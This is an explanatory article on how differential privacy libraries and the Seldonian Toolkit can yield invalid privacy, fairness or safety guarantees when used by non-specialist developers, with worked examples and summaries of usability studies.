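# Risks of shipping statistical safety guarantees as software libraries to non-specialist developers

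## What a statistical guarantee states and what a library leaves to its user

A statistical guarantee is a proved statement that, if listed conditions hold, a bad outcome has at most a stated probability or an information leak has at most a stated size. Researchers have such proofs for publishing statistics about people without exposing individuals, for training models under a fairness constraint, and for putting error bars around a model's answers. Companies and universities now package these methods as software libraries, or toolkits, which developers can use without writing the method themselves and often without reading its code. Many of the intended users are non-specialist developers, who can program or analyse data but have no training in the statistics behind the guarantee. A library can check some of the conditions in the proof, but the developer who uses it is responsible for the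 rest.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the average of six people's values, the whole numbers from 10 to 15. The developer passes them to the mean function in Diffprivlib, IBM's open-source Python library for differential privacy (a mathematical standard for limiting what published results reveal about any one person). *I inherently just trust that it works* (Song, Sarathy and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the output. The function prints a warning that the caller has specified no bounds, that it will therefore take them from the data, and that this "will result in additional privacy leakage". It still returns an answer, 12.4856, which the developer copies into a report and calls private. A comparable call in OpenDP, a library from a project led by Harvard University, returns an error message and no number.

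To judge whether "private" is true here, one has to examine each part of the guarantee. It sets a numerical bound on some event. The probability in it comes either from the data or from random numbers inside the program. It protects a unit, which may be a person or only a row in a table. It holds under certain conditions and for a certain number of uses, often just one.

### Differential privacy, part by part

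Differential privacy is a property of a randomised computation: its output distribution barely changes when one person's data change. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. A computation M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S).

The privacy parameter ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.4, for instance, no output can be more than e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 times as likely with a person's real data as with any other data in its place. A common relaxation adds a small constant, δ_DP, to the right-hand side of the inequality. The subscript distinguishes it from the failure probability δ in other guarantees.

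All the probability in this formula comes from random numbers the computer draws. The dataset stays fixed, and the inequality must hold for every possible dataset. So the developer doesn't have to assume anything about where the data came from, which is rare among statistical guarantees and a large part of the method's appeal.

The standard way to meet the definition comes from Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper. The program works out the true answer and adds random noise in proportion to the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the true answer. In the Laplace mechanism the noise follows a Laplace distribution, a sharp peak at zero with exponential tails on both sides, and

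noise scale = sensitivity / ε.

The proof relies on the density of Laplace noise falling by at most a factor of e over each scale-length. Swapping one person's data shifts the peak by at most the sensitivity, which is ε scale-lengths, so the density at any given output changes by at most a factor of e^ε.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and the developer limits salaries to between 0 and 100,000. One person's salary can then move the average by at most 100,000/1,000 = 100. At ε = 0.4 the noise scale is 100/0.4 = 250, so the published figure will be off by 250 on average, which is acceptable for most purposes.

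Suppose the developer publishes three averages about the same employees (salary, bonus, overtime pay), each at ε = 0.4. An attacker can combine all three, so the ratios multiply to e^0.4 · e^0.4 · e^0.4 = e^1.2, and the total ε is 1.2. An attacker who starts out 50-50 between two possible records for a colleague can reach at most 60% confidence from one release and 77% from all three. The privacy budget is the total ε that all releases from the same data may use, and someone has to set that total and track how much of it has been used.

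Diffprivlib includes an accountant that adds up the privacy budget each query uses and raises an error when the total exceeds a ceiling (IBM, *Source code for diffprivlib.accountant*). The default ceiling is infinity, so our developer's three queries all run without an error. With a ceiling of 1.0, the third would fail. The total is also stored inside the running program, so a colleague who queries the same table from another machine starts again at zero unless someone transfers the earlier record by hand.

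Omitting the bounds in the opening case is more serious than the word "additional" in the warning suggests. When the caller gives no bounds, IBM's source code for the mean takes the smallest and largest values in the data, computes the sensitivity from them, and truncates the noisy answer to that range. With the numbers 10 to 15, the function can never return anything above 15. If 1,000 replaces the 15, the upper bound becomes 1,000, the true mean becomes 176.7, and at the default ε of 1.0 the function returns something above 15 in about 81% of runs. Because an answer above 15 has probability zero on one dataset and 0.81 on its neighbour, no ε, however large, satisfies the inequality. The developer's 12.4856 therefore has no differential privacy guarantee, even though it looks noisy.

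The unit protected is easier to overlook because nothing on the screen refers to it. Diffprivlib's documentation for the mean describes ε, the bounds and the noise, but not whose data the noise hides. The code calculates sensitivity as the range divided by the number of entries, which treats each entry as one person. If the salary table holds twelve monthly payslips per employee, one employee can move the average twelve times as far as the code assumes. The guarantee for each employee is then ε = 12 × 0.4 = 4.8, and the permitted ratio rises from 1.49 to about 120. Wilson, Zhang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Differentially Private SQL with Bounded User Contribution* that existing systems assumed at most one database record per individual.

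Google's basic building blocks have a setting for the maximum number of rows per user, but Google's *Differential Privacy* documentation warns that the library "neither verifies nor enforces this limit". Enforcing it means grouping the whole dataset by user, which Google leaves to a higher-level tool, Privacy on Beam. Grouping requires knowing which rows belong to the same person. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that an organisation then has to attach stable identifiers to its records, which itself reduces privacy.

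"One person's data change" can mean that a record takes a different value, or that someone adds or removes it. In *Don't use diffprivlib*, Damien Desfontaines, who maintains a different library and discloses the conflict of interest, found that Diffprivlib does not document which meaning it uses. He also found that its code for the mean assumes a changed value, while its code for histograms assumes an added or removed record. Removing a record lowers one bar of a histogram by one, but changing a record can lower one bar and raise another, which doubles the effect. A histogram at a nominal ε of 0.4 therefore has an ε of 0.8 by the standard used for the mean, and adding the nominal figures for the mean and the histogram gives a total with no clear meaning.

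### Confidence levels and fairness metrics

Other guarantees concern a model's behaviour. A Seldonian algorithm is a learning algorithm that returns a model violating a user-defined constraint with probability at most δ, or returns no model. Write a for the algorithm, D for its dataset and g for a function that is above zero exactly when a model misbehaves. The tutorial from UMass, the University of Massachusetts, then states the requirement as

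Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The failure probability δ is the largest allowed chance that the guarantee fails, and the confidence level is 1 − δ. Even specialists use these terms inconsistently. The tutorial uses "confidence level" for δ, so a developer may see the same setting written as 0.05 in one place and 95% in another.

Here the randomness is in the dataset D, so the guarantee describes how the procedure would perform over many datasets. If 1,000 firms each drew their own dataset from the same population and ran the same algorithm at δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 of them would end up with a model that breaks the constraint. Any one firm's finished model either breaks the constraint or doesn't, and the 95% confidence level is not a 95% chance that this particular model is safe.

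The two readings can differ greatly, because runs that return no model count as successes. If data are so scarce that 900 of the 1,000 firms get no model, all 50 permitted failures may be among the 100 models the other firms receive. The guarantee would still hold, even though half of the models in use would violate the constraint.

A confidence level depends on conditions that differential privacy does not require, above all that the data are a fair sample of the population in which the model will be used. Confidence that every check holds also falls as more checks are run, much as a privacy budget runs down with use. Someone who runs twenty independent checks, each with a failure probability of at most 0.05, has up to a 64% chance that at least one of them fails. Coverage guarantees for a model's error bars, which bound how often the bars miss the truth, likewise describe a procedure and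 have their own conditions on the data.

A fairness metric, by contrast, is a number comparing a model's decisions or errors between groups, and it guarantees nothing by itself. The UMass tutorial uses the example of requiring that the gap between men's and women's false-positive rates not exceed 0.01. Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 men and 200 women who should all get a negative result, and it wrongly flags 21 of the men and 19 of the women. The measured gap is exactly 0.01, so a dashboard would show a pass. But an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from −0.05 to 0.07. The measurement becomes a statement with a failure probability only when the interval is attached, and this interval is too wide to establish whether the model meets the constraint.

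### Three ways the final claim can be false

Eventually someone turns the library's output into an assurance claim, a statement to users, auditors or regulators that a system meets a safety, privacy or fairness requirement. Such a claim can fail because the code is wrong, the caller violates a condition of the guarantee, or someone overstates a true result.

If a library's code is wrong, even a careful caller gets a false guarantee. Song and colleagues describe such an error in Diffprivlib's function for averaging data with gaps, which leaves blanks out of the average but counts them when computing the sensitivity. If 500 of the firm's 1,000 salary entries are blank, one person can move the average by 200, but the function computes 100, so a stated ε of 0.4 is really at least 0.8. Other errors come from the way computers round decimal numbers. Desfontaines explains that naive noise generation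 can let an attacker confirm a guess about a specific person with certainty, and Google lists rounding vulnerabilities in its own libraries as a known issue.

Code may behave exactly as documented even when the caller breaks a condition. Stricter software prevents some of these errors but hides others. OpenDP will not compute the mean until the caller supplies bounds, but it cannot check where the bounds came from. One library developer whom Song and colleagues interviewed expected data scientists to look up the minimum and maximum privately and enter those. Doing so breaks the same condition as in the opening case, but without a warning. According to an older version of the OpenDP documentation, if the data do not fit the declared description, there is no promise of privacy or correctness, and the function may return a result with no error message.

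The remaining failure, overstating the guarantee, can occur even when the computation is correct. When Google released its library, Guevara (2019) wrote in *Enabling developers and organizations to use differential privacy* that results from such analysis "do not allow any individual's data to be distinguished or re-identified". The definition only limits how much an attacker can learn, by an amount that depends on ε. At ε = 1.2, the attacker in the salary example may go from 50% to 77% confidence, so some distinguishing is still possible. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, uses a vendor's promise that re-identification will be "impossible" to show why organisations need help interpreting such claims.

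Some cases are hard to classify. In the opening example, the developer ignored a warning, so strictly speaking the caller broke a condition. But IBM's programmers chose to print a number even when the guarantee no longer held. One of the library developers in the interviews defended this design because it reduces friction and encourages people to explore, while an experienced user in the same study asked why the library did not simply throw an error. Diffprivlib's maintainers told Desfontaines that they never meant it for production use as it stands, and its package page now restricts the public release to research and education, though the same page also offers machine learning with differential privacy "in 30 seconds". The user's argument is stronger, since a developer in a hurry is likely to copy the number and skip the warning. Keeping the three failures separate is still useful because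 they need different remedies, and a patch that fixes wrong code does not correct an overstated press release.

### The case for packaging guarantees

Hand-written code is still not the safer choice. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual sources of error in differential privacy software: miscalculated sensitivity, processing steps that depend on the data when they should not, mishandled budgets, insecure random numbers, and rounding. A developer writing from scratch can make all of these errors and has nobody to notice them. Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof about the program, would rule out whole classes of these errors, but Cebere and colleagues report little practical adoption because it requires specialised languages that fit badly into existing systems. Not every organisation can hire an expert, either. So few people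 build these libraries that Song and colleagues did not disclose which interviewee had worked on which library.

A well-designed library can also make decisions for the caller. *Tumult Analytics* (Berghel, Bohannon and colleagues, 2022) describes a library that aims to require no expert-level mathematics. The analyst opens a session by stating the privacy budget and the unit of privacy. Every later query has to go through that session, which deducts what the query uses and keeps the total within the budget. Each processing step has a rule for how much it can increase the difference between two neighbouring datasets, and the software combines these rules into a privacy proof for the whole program. The US Census Bureau, the Internal Revenue Service and the Wikimedia Foundation had all adopted the library by 2022. The analyst still had to supply the bounds for capping values and know how many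 records one person contributes.

A fix to a shared library reaches everyone who updates, and outsiders can inspect an open library, as Desfontaines did, but not a closed product. Sharing code also spreads mistakes. Desfontaines reports that a completely different tool had adopted Diffprivlib's broken method of adding noise, and thinks adequate disclaimers would probably have prevented this.

How often each failure happens is an empirical question, and the evidence is very uneven. Mathematical analysis can establish exactly what a proof covers, but not whether anyone's data meet its conditions. Experiments count the mistakes developers make when using a library. Ngong, Near and Feng (2024) tested four libraries with 24 US data practitioners. In the study by Song and colleagues, three of nine Diffprivlib users computed a private mean correctly at the first attempt, compared with all eight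 OpenDP users. Samples this small can show that a mistake is easy to make and that library design matters, but they can't establish how often developers make the mistake in practice. Song and colleagues also recruited from a mailing list for people interested in differential privacy, who probably do better than the average developer.

Audits of library code directly test whether the code is wrong. Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their audit shows that such errors exist, but not whether any of them has exposed anyone. Records of deployed systems show which parameters organisations chose and what they told the public, so they are the natural place to look for overstatement. Interviews and surveys cover ordinary practice but rely on what people recall and will admit. Field data on misreported confidence levels come closest to measuring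 a failure rate, because researchers can compare a tool's stated error rate with the rate that occurred. Those data come from commercial A/B testing, which compares versions of a web page on live visitors, and from brain-imaging software, so they apply to privacy or fairness libraries only by analogy.

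## The Seldonian Toolkit: what its proof covers and what a user can break

The Seldonian Toolkit is a set of Python libraries, with a drag-and-drop interface, for training machine-learning models under safety and fairness constraints that the user writes. It offers the Seldonian guarantee from the previous section, that with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm does not return a model that violates the constraint. The proof is only a few lines long, so one can break its conditions one at a time and calculate how much of the guarantee still holds.

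Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They wanted to shift responsibility for making an algorithm behave well from its user to its designer, since many users are experts in their own fields but not in statistics. Their examples of users range from a child with a Lego robotics kit to a researcher building part of a self-driving car. On *AI Safety*, their University of Massachusetts tutorial website, they add that when a system misbehaves, the question should not be "what did the user do wrong".

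Hoag, Kostas and colleagues (2023) packaged the method in *Seldonian Toolkit*, for software engineers who are "typically neither domain experts nor ML experts". The toolkit's home page, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, offers it to "researchers, data scientists, and beginners". One high-stakes worked example, the toolkit's *Example* on diabetes, tunes the calculator that sets how much insulin a patient injects before a meal.

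There is a strong case for relieving the user of the work of preventing unfair predictions. Thomas and colleagues simulated 1,000 job applicants from two groups of equal size and used ordinary linear regression to predict aptitude, on a scale from about −3 to 3, from résumé quality. Over 10,000 such datasets, the predictions favoured one group by 0.67 on average, even though the data contained no bias and the regression was not given the applicants' groups. Infinite data would have given the same gap. The usual remedy is to penalise the gap during training, which requires the user to choose the penalty's weight. In the simulation, a weight of about 4.9 reduced the average gap to 0.1, but finding that weight took far more data than a real user would have. A Seldonian algorithm lets the user specify the 0.1 directly.

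### From a constraint to a safety test

The user supplies a dataset, a constraint and a failure probability δ. In one of Hoag and colleagues' examples, a model decides on loans, and its approval rates for men and women may differ by at most 0.15. The user writes this as

abs((PR | [M]) − (PR | [F])) − 0.15 ≤ 0,

where PR is the positive rate, here the share of a group that the model approves. The left-hand side is the function g, which is above zero exactly when the model breaks the constraint.

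The toolkit's core library, the engine, splits the dataset into candidate data and safety data. A step called candidate selection uses the candidate data to pick one model, aiming for the best performance among models that look likely to pass the safety test. The safety test then runs that model on the safety data and computes an upper confidence bound on g, a number that the true g exceeds with probability at most δ. If the bound is zero or less, the engine returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

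For a compound constraint like the one on loans, the engine bounds each piece separately and gives each a share of δ (Seldonian Toolkit reference page, *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.BaseNode*). Suppose the interval for men's approval rate is 0.52 to 0.60 and the interval for women's is 0.48 to 0.56. The gap is then at most 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12, so the upper bound on g is −0.03 and the model passes.

With a for the algorithm and D for the dataset, as before, the claim to prove is

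Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Once the candidate data are fixed, so is the candidate model. If that model satisfies the constraint, returning it is safe. If it violates the constraint, its true g is above zero, and it passes the safety test only when the upper bound on g is zero or less, which is below the true value. That happens with probability at most δ. A refusal to return a model counts as g = 0, which is safe by definition. The inequality therefore holds however bad candidate selection was.

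The proof holds only if the safety data played no part in choosing the model. The engine keeps that data separate when it splits the table, but it cannot control how the data was used before then. A developer breaks the condition by starting from a neural network that a colleague has already trained on the whole table, and inspecting the network's weights would not reveal the problem.

The toolkit accepts any number of constraints, each with its own δ, and the total chance of returning a model that violates any of them is at most the largest single δ. The formal definition covers the constraints only one by one, and adding the separate limits for ten constraints at δ = 0.05 would give 50%. The actual limit is 5% because a model has to pass every test, so one that violates a constraint is returned only if it passes the test for that constraint. Adding constraints does make the toolkit more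 likely to refuse to return a model.

The method did well when specialists ran it. Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard algorithms overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, with a gap of roughly 0.3 grade points, while two versions of the Seldonian algorithm kept the gap within the chosen limit of 0.05. In 200 trials on a simulator of diabetic patients, their algorithm never changed the insulin policy in a way that made low blood sugar more common, but a standard algorithm often did. They describe these experiments as proof of principle.

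### Running it again after a refusal

The engine can return "No Solution Found" often, which is awkward for a developer with a deadline. In Hoag and colleagues' example with synthetic house prices, the engine needed about 1,000 data points before it could return a model. The message is the same whether there is too little data or no model could meet the constraint. The obvious response is to change a setting and try again.

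The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* warns against repeated attempts because the guarantee applies to a single run. If each run fails with probability at most δ, the chance of at least one failure in k runs can be as large as kδ, up to a maximum of 1. For δ = 0.05 and ten runs, that is 50%. If every run uses fresh, independent data, the maximum is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so collecting new data before each attempt helps only a little. Rerunning the test whenever more records arrive is a similar mistake.

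The 50% is an upper bound, and the real risk may be far lower. Nearly identical models tested on the same safety data tend to pass or fail together, which keeps the total risk closer to 5%. If all the candidate models are safe and are refused only because there is too little data, rerunning can't do harm. But the developer doesn't know which situation applies.

The ceiling can also be too low, because it assumes that the developer learns nothing from the safety data except that the model failed. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Changelog*, the engine now has a method for reading the upper bounds after a safety test, which helps with debugging because it shows how far the model missed. If the developer uses the size of the miss to choose between two fixes after each refusal, the number of models that might come up for testing doubles every round (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), and the calculation has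 to cover all of them. After four runs the ceiling is 15 × 0.05 = 75%. After five it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

A developer can avoid this by fixing the number of runs beforehand and dividing δ among them. For example, ten runs at δ = 0.005 keep the total within 5%. *SNPL* (2025), a paper on choosing safe policies from many candidates, lists such multiple-testing corrections and data splitting among the standard valid approaches. But with the kind of bound the engine uses, the smaller δ requires about 2.5 times as much safety data for the same margin, and a developer whose runs fail for lack of data is unlikely to have that much. Diffprivlib's accountant has faults, but it can stop a query once the privacy budget has run out. The Seldonian documentation doesn't describe a similar tool for counting runs.

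### How many returned models are unsafe

A developer can also misread the result without changing anything in the toolkit. For example, someone might run the engine once at δ = 0.05, get a model, and tell a manager that it is 95% likely to be safe. This is the misreading described in the previous section. The size of the error depends on what share of candidate models are unsafe and what shares of the safe and unsafe candidates pass the test.

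Suppose 1,000 teams do the same, each with its own data, on a hard problem where 90% of candidate models are unsafe. The safety test passes 5% of the unsafe models, as δ allows, and 50% of the safe ones, so 45 of the 900 unsafe candidates and 50 of the 100 safe ones get through. The engine returns an unsafe model in 45 of 1,000 runs, or 4.5%, so the guarantee holds, but 45 of the 95 models that teams receive, or 47%, are unsafe.

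In general, if a share q of candidates is unsafe, and the test passes a share α of unsafe candidates and β of safe ones, then

share of returned models that are unsafe = qα / (qα + (1 − q)β).

If q is 10% and the other numbers stay the same, the share falls to about 1%. With the same δ, then, almost none of the returned models could be unsafe, or nearly half could be, because the proof limits α but not q or β.

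Candidate selection is meant to keep q low by looking for models that should pass. However, the University of Massachusetts' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* reports that this step tends to be overconfident when accuracy and the constraint conflict. The paper compensates by doubling the width of the interval at that stage, which it calls "a hack". A high q is still plausible, since people usually want a constraint because accuracy and fairness conflict.

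The 47% is less serious than it sounds, because most of the unsafe models that teams received would be only slightly unsafe. A valid test passes as many as 5% of unsafe models only when they are barely over the limit, and it passes models far over the limit much less often.

A careful developer can check this with the toolkit's Experiments library. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, the library runs an algorithm many times on growing amounts of data and plots its performance, how often it returns a solution, and how often it fails. If the failure plot counts refusals as successes, as the definition does, then dividing the failure rate by the solution rate gives the share of returned solutions that fail. In the example, the failure plot alone would show 4.5%, but dividing that by the 9.5% solution rate gives about 47%.

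Thomas and colleagues carefully explain δ in terms of many datasets, and write that it isn't meaningful to speak of the probability that one particular model is safe. Hoag and colleagues are easier to misread. In their loan example, a user can set δ = 0.001 to get 99.9% confidence that the model will meet the constraint on new data. Few readers would realize that this figure describes results across many hypothetical datasets.

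### Student's t-test and rare harms

Everything so far has assumed that the upper bound in the safety test is valid. One way to get such a bound is Hoeffding's inequality. For m independent safety cases, each with a value somewhere in a known range of width b,

upper bound = sample mean + b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

It holds for any distribution within that range. Student's t-test gives a different bound,

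upper bound = sample mean + t · s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation in the sample and t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. This uses the spread that the data actually show and is usually much tighter. It is exact only if the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true for large samples and may be badly false for small or lopsided ones. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an approximation quasi-Seldonian.

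The t-test's approximation is good for common outcomes. For a model with a 10% error rate and 1,000 safety cases, the t-test adds a margin of 1.6 percentage points and Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9. Hoeffding's inequality would need about six times as much data to match the t-test. Most developers would accept the t-test's drawback, which is that it passes a model just over a 10% limit about 6% of the time instead of at most 5%.

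The stated failure probability can be far too low when harms are rare. Thomas and colleagues mention a tumour classifier that may miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumours. Suppose the safety data contain 100 malignant tumours and the model's true miss rate is 0.5%, five times the limit. The chance that it misses none of the 100 is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. When that happens, the sample mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the upper bound is also zero and the model passes. The real failure probability is therefore 61%, compared with the stated 5%.

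Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper bound of 12% on the same data, so the model would be rejected. But certifying a limit of 0.1% with this inequality would take about 1.5 million malignant tumours, even if the model missed none of them. Thomas and colleagues justify quasi-Seldonian algorithms on the grounds that strict bounds can require an impractical amount of data and that medical researchers routinely use t-tests.

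For yes-or-no outcomes, though, the Clopper-Pearson bound is a third option. It works directly from the binomial distribution, is valid at any sample size, and would certify the 0.1% limit after 2,995 malignant tumours without a miss. A large hospital network might have that many. The index of functions in the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Engine documentation* includes a Clopper-Pearson bound, but lists it among the utilities for tuning settings.

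The Experiments library is unlikely to reveal the problem. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Version alpha* explains that, for classification and regression, the library can create its many datasets by resampling the one the developer already has. If the original data contain none of the unusual tumours that the model misses, no resample will contain one, and the failure plot will show no failures.

The developers acknowledge the approximation in the same notes, writing that the t-test relies on "reasonable but possibly false assumptions" and that the engine will run true Seldonian algorithms once they have added Hoeffding's inequality. That addition was first among the features they planned for spring 2023. In June 2026 it was still listed in the Seldonian Toolkit's *Coming soon*, and the changelog has no entry for it. One built-in constraint, the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.CVaRSQeBaseNode*,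 does use a proved bound. It limits the average of the worst tenth of squared errors, following theorems that Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller published in 2019. For ordinary constraints, the t-test is the only bound listed in the reference pages.

The code that computes the bound has also had a bug, since fixed. According to the changelog, the engine used the wrong sample size for its confidence intervals "in some edge cases". The changelog doesn't give the direction or size of the error, but such errors can be large. For example, if a program counted 1,000 rows when only 100 were relevant to the constraint, its margin would be about three times too narrow.

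### Populations, corrupted data and hazards nobody specified

Both bounds require independent cases. The engine treats each row as a separate data point, so it counts twelve identical rows for each of 100 people as 1,200 cases. The t-test margin is then about 3.5 times too narrow, and a model just over the limit passes 32% of the time instead of 5%. The payslip example in the previous section shows the same problem with a different kind of guarantee.

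The guarantee also requires that the population the model is used on match the one the data came from. In the Overview, the developers give the example of a model that is fair in Los Angeles but may not be fair in New York, and they state that their algorithms give no high-confidence guarantee when the population differs. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate for people under 60 and 25% for everyone older. In a place where a fifth of people are in the older group, the overall rate is 9%, which is under a limit of 10%, but where two fifths are, it rises to 13%. Neither a smaller δ nor more data from the first place would change this.

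Corrupted data can do even more damage. The developers warn that someone who can alter "even a few points" can make the algorithms extremely unsafe, particularly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns a policy for making a series of decisions. This is because the engine estimates how a new policy would perform from records of the old one, and gives each recorded episode more weight the more likely its actions are under the new policy. The engine's manual, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* for programmers, includes a sample file in which the old policy took every action with probability 0.25. If an episode has five such actions and the new policy is certain to take all five, the episode gets a weight of 4⁵ = 1,024.

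Another constraint in the same manual requires the new policy to score at least 0.5. Suppose the policy's true score is zero, and an attacker hides four false episodes, each with a score of 1, among 1,000 safety episodes. The estimated average jumps to 4.1, the t-test puts the lower bound at 0.73, and the policy passes. The attacker would also have to get that policy through candidate selection, presumably with more false episodes. With Hoeffding's inequality, the policy would have failed the safety test, because the huge range of possible weights would have made the margin enormous.

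The algorithm will not find a risk that the user hasn't thought of, as both the Science paper and the Overview make clear. In the diabetes experiment, the constraint covered low blood sugar. The training objective also discouraged high blood sugar, but no probability bound applied to that risk.

Sometimes the user can't constrain every hazard. With the students' grades, any model would either predict higher grades on average for one gender or overrate one gender relative to the other, so the user can constrain one of these and has to accept the other. A non-specialist can make that choice as well as anyone, provided somebody explains that there is a choice. The toolkit's developers think that a wider group including social scientists and representatives of the people affected, rather than individual computer scientists, should define fairness for something like loans.

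Researchers have worked on several of these limits. The home page lists methods for training a model on one city's data so that it stays fair in a city with different demographics, for protecting reinforcement learning against corrupted data, and for checking the proofs by machine. According to the Overview, the methods for changed populations and corrupted data are not in the toolkit. These methods also replace the original conditions with new ones. No method can guarantee anything about an arbitrary new population, so the user of a method for changed populations has to specify how the new population may differ, and can get that wrong.

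Machine-checked proofs are valuable for establishing whether the theorem follows from its assumptions, but they can't show that a hospital's data meet those assumptions. A proof about the algorithm also wouldn't have revealed the bug in the number of cases unless it covered the Python code.

### The promise and the small print

Hoag and colleagues' abstract describes the toolkit as "provably guaranteeing those requirements will be satisfied". That sentence leaves out the probability, which the paper includes elsewhere, and the fact that the engine uses an approximate bound. The Seldonian Toolkit's loan tutorial is more exact, describing the algorithms as "technically quasi-Seldonian" because of the t-test. The approximation matters little for the students' grades, but for the tumours it is the difference between 5% and 61%, which the word "technically" understates.

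A beginner may not get that far. The introductory exercise in the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C* ends with the program printing the word "True" and two model weights. In the University of Massachusetts' *Candidate Selection* tutorial, a congratulatory message describes the reader's algorithm as "ensuring (with high probability) that all behavioral constraints are satisfied!" The tutorial uses the term quasi-Seldonian, but the reader has to remember what it means.

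The documentation also describes δ carelessly. The engine's reference page and the University of Massachusetts tutorial both call it a confidence level. One sentence in the Overview gives the chance of undesirable behaviour as "at most 1−δ", which would be 95% for δ = 0.05. This is clearly a slip, because the same page defines δ correctly several times.

But a developer who mistakes δ for the confidence level may enter 0.95, which makes the margin added to the measured error rate negative under the formula in the tutorials. If the limit is 10% and a model makes errors in 11% of 1,000 safety cases, setting δ to 0.05 gives an upper bound of 12.6%, and the model fails. With δ = 0.95, the bound drops to 9.4%, so the model passes even though its measured error rate is over the limit.

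We don't know whether developers make these mistakes in practice. Hoag and colleagues mention six groups of computer science graduate students at the University of Massachusetts who were using the toolkit and sending feedback, but they don't report what the students found difficult or got wrong. Nobody appears to have published a user study of the toolkit with non-specialists, or an account of its use in a deployed product. The engine is also at an early stage. According to its package page, *Core library for Seldonian algorithms*, it is at version 0.8.8, and versions starting with 0 are pre-releases.

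## Experiments and issue reports: developers using differential privacy libraries

Researchers have watched people use differential privacy libraries, but nobody seems to have done the same for the Seldonian Toolkit. In both of the main experiments, people got invalid results most often with the library they found easiest, and they usually didn't notice.

Ngong, Stenger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners*, recruited 24 US data practitioners. Half knew the basics of differential privacy and half were novices. Each participant used one of four libraries, with three people from each group per library: Diffprivlib, OpenDP, Tumult Analytics, and PipelineDP, a Python framework from Google and the open-source group OpenMined. They had one hour, an invented table of restaurant visits and a total privacy budget of ε = 1.2. The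 tasks were to count the visits on each weekday and calculate the total and average time visitors spent there. Everyone got a handout and a tutorial with working examples.

| Library | Tasks finished | Correct among those finished | Usability score (0–100) | Net promoter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffprivlib | All three, by everyone | None of the sums or averages | 63.9 | 33 |
| Tumult Analytics | Most | All | 57.6 | −17 |
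| PipelineDP | Most | Most | 54.5 | −33 |
| OpenDP | Only the count | All | 38.2 | −67 |

The net promoter score is the percentage of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who would not. With six raters, a score of 33 means two more fans than critics, and −17 means one more critic than fans.

All six Diffprivlib users got the sensitivity wrong in the second and third tasks. The count was easier because one visit changes a count by one. For a sum, the developer has to state the most that one person could change the total, and cap the data to make that true. Suppose a developer assumes that nobody stays longer than 60 minutes, adds up Monday's minutes, and asks for noise with a sensitivity of 60 and an ε of 0.4. If one guest stayed for ten hours and the developer never capped the value, that guest changes the total by 600, and the real ε for that guest is 4.0.

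No error or warning appeared. Ngong and colleagues explain that all six users had computed their totals in Pandas, the usual Python library for handling tables, and then passed the result to Diffprivlib to add noise. Diffprivlib received only one number, so it couldn't check what any one person had contributed to it.

Three of the six were experts, so knowing the theory didn't prevent the mistake. One of these experts found that few visitors came more than once a day and concluded that "we can just set the sensitivity to one". But differential privacy also has to protect the few who came twice, and for them the real ε would be double the stated one. Another expert, whose answer to the third task also wasn't private, said during that task that the library "isn't adding that much more time to my typical process".

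OpenDP users took nearly 30 minutes on average to do the first task, compared with under 15 for Tumult Analytics users, and none of them finished the second or third. They got stuck 79 times and recovered 22 times, partly because the error messages came from Rust, a programming language most of them didn't know.

Random noise also makes ordinary bugs harder to see. A PipelineDP user grouped the visits by text labels, but the data used whole numbers, so the program found no matching visits and returned zeros with added noise. The user, an expert, thought the result was just "very noisy". The bug didn't violate anyone's privacy, but it made the output useless.

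Six people per library is a very small sample. If the six Diffprivlib users were chosen at random, their results would be consistent with any true failure rate from about 54% to 100%. Participants also had only an hour, and some OpenDP users might have finished with a second hour. More time would probably have helped the Diffprivlib users less, because they saw nothing on the screen to suggest a problem.

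### A second experiment, with incomes

Song and colleagues compared only Diffprivlib and OpenDP. They watched ten graduate researchers and seven software developers compute a private average of incomes. The nine Diffprivlib users took 7.5 minutes and ran into 1.5 errors on average, while the eight OpenDP users took 18.4 minutes and ran into 7.3. Six of the Diffprivlib users and none of the OpenDP users got the average wrong at the first attempt. The six realised their mistake only after a researcher prompted them.

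Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 17 people, all six would have been among Diffprivlib users only 0.7% of the time. However, two of the eight OpenDP users needed significant help. If they also count as failures, at least six of the eight failures would be among Diffprivlib users by chance about 11% of the time. The paper also describes the assignment of people to libraries as random in one place and deliberately balanced in another, and it discloses that one of its authors develops one of the libraries. The result for Diffprivlib is still believable because a separate team, Ngong and colleagues, found much the same thing.

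Five of the nine Diffprivlib users left out the bounds, as in the earlier example with the numbers 10 to 15, so the software took them from the data. Taking bounds from the data breaks the privacy guarantee even in software that never truncates its answers, because the amount of noise itself reveals information about the data.

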